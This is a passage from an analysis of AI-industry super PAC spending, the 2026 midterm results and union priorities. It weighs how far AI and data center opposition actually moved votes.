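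The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, which the unions oppose. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, Stan reported, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. The five building trades unions that joined OpenAI's data center coalition were therefore partners with a company whose president was helping to fund a campaign against the state laws their own federation wants.

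Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead its central nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal protections, a position close to the AFL-CIO's. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and had given it $40 million in total by August, Jenkins reported.

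Sledge (2026) wrote in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. But in the second quarter, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats. Even if none of that came from Anthropic, a large gift for other purposes makes it easier for a nonprofit to spend the rest of its money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's bipartisan super PAC.

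Two Democratic operatives started a third group, Guardrails Alliance, in June. Its backers include union members, AI safety researchers, progressives, and current and former OpenAI employees. It campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules, so its program is the closest to the AFL-CIO's, but support from individual union members does not make the group part of the federation. At the end of June it had nearly $400,000, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million left after moving $20 million to its affiliates.

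Voters who saw these groups' ads often wouldn't have known that AI was involved. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, collected more than 175 ads that AI super PACs ran in state and federal races. Jenkins reported that most of them don't discuss AI as a campaign issue. A candidate's win with the help of such ads therefore doesn't show that voters agree with the donors about AI, though it may show that the money was useful.

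The two networks sometimes supported the same candidate. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws.

### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive AI fight of the year was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in New York City. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The law covers the safety of the most advanced models, not software that manages workers.

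It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Jenkins reported that three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, including $13 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC and $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance. Other counts differ somewhat. Sledge found that the two large networks alone spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42% of the $50.7 million they put into all primaries.

Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had stopped a prominent supporter of AI regulation but gained little in policy, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a data center moratorium, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Asked by Axios about the result, the group's co-founder didn't celebrate and talked about backing future candidates.

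Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He thought the backlash against its attacks brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did make Bores better known. But Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and $19 million of friendly advertising could raise a little-known candidate's numbers without any backlash. Because both sides' spending rose together, the effect of each can't be determined from the result.

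The primary also couldn't show whether voters prefer candidates who want to regulate AI, because both leading candidates wanted to. The AFL-CIO might face many similar races in 2028. If every serious candidate supports some regulation, unions will have to choose between them based on the details or on other issues.

After the primaries, the AI groups became more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. A simpler explanation, which White gives for the crypto groups, is that spending small sums on candidates who are going to win anyway earns goodwill in Congress and produces an impressive success rate.

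Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

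In July, Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republicans it considered supportive of AI accountability. Public First later called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cited. If Republicans on both sides of the AI debate lost, their party affiliation probably hurt them more than their position on AI.

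### The November results

*A labor look at the November 2026 election results* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with Alaska and Mississippi still undecided on November 6. It also reports that they were projected to win 259 of the 435 House seats. That would give them an 83-seat majority.

Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO counted a record 639 union members among the winners at all levels of government, up from 273 the year before, when far fewer offices were up for election. In Maine, Troy Jackson, a logger and union member, defeated the Republican senator Susan Collins. The United Auto Workers and the state's AFL-CIO had helped him beat the party establishment's choice in the primary. An ironworker, a firefighter, a Forest Service smokejumper and a nurse won House seats. In Minnesota, every statewide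 candidate endorsed by labor won, according to the Minnesota AFL-CIO's *Minnesota’s 2026 Election was Union-Made* (2026).

Union households favored Democrats by 22 percentage points in the CNBC Voter Poll, compared with 8 points in 2024 and 16 in 2020. The AFL-CIO cited exit polls showing a similar margin of 21 points. CNBC found that about one in six voters lived in a union household. If these voters had split as they did in 2024, with the same turnout, the Democrats' national margin would have been about 2.3 points smaller (14 points divided by six), a difference that matters in a close race but explains only part of a landslide.

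It is harder to tell how much the unions contributed to this swing. In Michigan, UAW volunteers knocked on 100,000 doors and made 500,000 calls. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, won the state's union households by 25 points, and Jocelyn Benson, the party's candidate for governor, won them by 27. Kamala Harris had won them by 10 in 2024. EconoTimes cautioned that the poll didn't establish how much the campaigning contributed to these margins or definitively explain what motivated the voters.

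Many voters outside unions moved the same way. Working-class voters shifted toward Democratic or independent candidates in nearly every Senate race, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reported in *Working-Class Voters Shifted Toward Democratic and Independent Candidates* (2026). Using the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people, Linley Sanders, Lodhi and Thomson-DeVeaux's *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reported shifts toward Democrats among young, Hispanic and Black voters and those with household incomes below $50,000. To isolate the unions' effect, a researcher would have to compare union members with similar nonunion workers, ideally in places where the unions did and didn't canvass.

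The unions may have made their clearest difference in turnout. *Voter enthusiasm among union members soars this time around* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that 83% of union members in an AFL-CIO survey were enthusiastic about voting, 10 points more than in 2022. Union voters made up 15% of the electorate, so the AFL-CIO would have reached its turnout goal of 16 million if about 107 million people voted. But many of these union members might have voted without a visit from a volunteer, since Trump's opponents had plenty of reasons to vote that year.

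Shuler called the result a "blue wave" that was "union-made." In the statement Gruenberg quoted, she said working people had elected candidates who would lower costs, raise wages, build a fairer economy and check the administration's attacks on their freedoms. AI wasn't among the reasons she gave.

### Did AI decide votes?

Others did give AI some of the credit. Voter anger over data centers helped Democrats win, according to Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, reluctantly reached a similar conclusion.

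The best evidence for this view comes from local ballot measures, because people voted on the subject itself. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests, Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

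These places presumably already had disputes over data centers, so the measures may exaggerate opposition nationwide. But in exit polls, large majorities of voters nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed a data center in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). More than half said data centers were a major factor in their vote.

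This differs from the surveys in which hardly anyone picked the issue, mainly because the questions were different. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote." A voter can call prices, health care, Trump and data centers all major factors, but can name only one top issue. If 55 of 100 voters call data centers a major factor and 3 put them first, the other 52 care about data centers but rank something else higher.

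Neither question measures whether the issue changed anyone's vote, either by moving a voter from a Republican to a Democrat or by bringing out someone who would have stayed home. If the 3% in the NBC poll had all switched from Republicans to Democrats over data centers, the margin would have moved by 6 points, enough to decide many close races, but it wouldn't have moved at all if they were all Democrats to begin with.

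The CBS exit polls suggest that fewer voters switched parties over data centers than the level of opposition implies. Most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition benefited the party. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that restricted data centers. So data centers could change votes mainly where the candidates differed on them.

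Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, and all three states have many data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). The poll came from Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, and voters who trust a party more on an issue don't necessarily vote for it for that reason.

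Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both courted data centers, and both turned more skeptical as the election approached. Abbott, a Republican, lost to Hinojosa, while Shapiro, a Democrat, won. Two races can't prove much, and Hinojosa may have been a more convincing opponent of data centers than Abbott. But the results fit a national swing against Republicans better than a revolt against everyone who had welcomed the industry.

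Campaign ads also provide no evidence that focusing on data centers won votes. Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. It is also possible that candidates in difficult districts were more willing to try the message.

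Prices and Trump explain the result more easily than AI does. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) reported that three-fourths of voters described the economy as "not good" or "poor." Most voters said inflation had caused their family at least moderate hardship. The AP poll also suggested that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Moderates overwhelmingly said Congress was doing too little to check the president, and many of them voted for Democrats.

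Health care also ranked far above AI. It was among voters' top three priorities in Gallup's October survey, along with the economy and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI, and another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their community.

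Reason argues that these rankings understate AI's effect, because people dislike data centers mainly for raising electricity prices, and voters worried about their electric bills will tell pollsters that their top issue is the cost of living. But voters were also worried about gas and groceries, which cost more for reasons that have little to do with data centers. AI did contribute to the anger over prices, though probably only modestly in most of the country.

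These campaigns and results mostly concerned data centers rather than AI at work, which is the main subject of the AFL-CIO's campaign. The federation can't count the 40 local results as victories for its program, because it wants union members to build data centers and some of its affiliates lobbied against restrictions.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Michigan and Texas, said that young union members in Michigan feared spending years on training, and going into debt for it, only for AI to take the jobs. He thought voters felt that the world was "less and less in their control" rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. Shuler says something similar about workers and technology, but Mamo's impressions come from conversations and can't show how many people felt this way.

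The Cygnal survey has a more encouraging result for the unions. Mills reported that when respondents were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers in the same group as health insurers and drug companies. The public still wanted AI regulated, as it had in the spring, but still voted on other issues. Politicians would have popular support for regulating AI, but wouldn't necessarily lose votes by doing nothing.

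### What unions want from Congress and the 2028 candidates

Union leaders quickly told the winners what they expected. "We lifted you up," one said, according to Common Dreams. "Now it's time for you to deliver for us." The Machinists and the office workers' union, OPEIU, called on Senator Chuck Schumer to step down as Senate Democratic leader. National Nurses United wanted health care cuts stopped. The United Electrical Workers, which is outside the AFL-CIO, asked for a $25 minimum wage, Medicare for All, higher taxes on the rich and the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to organize a union.

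Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, wants Congress to restore the bargaining rights that Trump took from federal workers. None of these demands mentions AI, but the ones about bargaining would affect its use at work. A federal agency doesn't have to negotiate over new software with employees who have lost their bargaining rights. If the PRO Act brought more private workers into unions, more of them could ask for the AI clauses that journalists and actors have won.

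The new Democratic majority can at least hold hearings on such bills. McIntosh wrote that Bobby Scott of Virginia will probably chair the House committee that handles labor law, replacing a Republican who co-sponsored a national bill to make union dues strictly voluntary. In the Senate, however, Democrats are 4 to 6 votes short of the 60 that most bills need to pass. To override a veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 to 13 Republican senators.

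Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pass a working-class agenda even if Trump vetoes it, because the vetoes would raise the stakes in 2028. This strategy could be particularly useful to the AFL-CIO on AI. If Congress passed a ban on firing people by software and Trump vetoed it, every presidential candidate would have to say whether they would sign it.

In an interview with Axios during the convention, Shuler's message to the 2028 contenders was "You're either with workers or you're with millionaires." She complained of "a dearth of leadership" on AI from elected officials. The federation's June resolution sets out its specific requests, chiefly legal guardrails, bargaining over new technology and a safety net for people who lose their jobs.

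Of the likely candidates, Gavin Newsom has responded most concretely, by signing most of the California unions' AI bills, including a weaker version of the one he vetoed in 2025. Pressure from the unions seems to have persuaded him to sign.

Axios reported that many other Democrats considering a run have called for more AI regulation, including governors who used to welcome AI projects. Some Republicans have as well. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an AI bill of rights, which didn't pass, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has become more critical of AI. The federation therefore has some reason to press both parties, as it promised, even though its voters and most of its allies are Democrats.

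Data centers will be a harder subject for the candidates, because supporting a moratorium, as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez does, would please the nurses but alarm the electricians. Mamo, the Democratic adviser, doubted that a ban was a good idea, because parts of the country want the development.

Mamo also admitted that Democrats didn't yet have "a robust policy response" to workers' fears about AI. He suggested training and perhaps rules on AI layoffs, but said it would be difficult to identify when automation had caused a job loss. The AFL-CIO has had a longer list of proposals since October 2025, and candidates who need a program could take much of it from that list. They would still have to work out who pays for the safety net, because the federation hasn't specified that.
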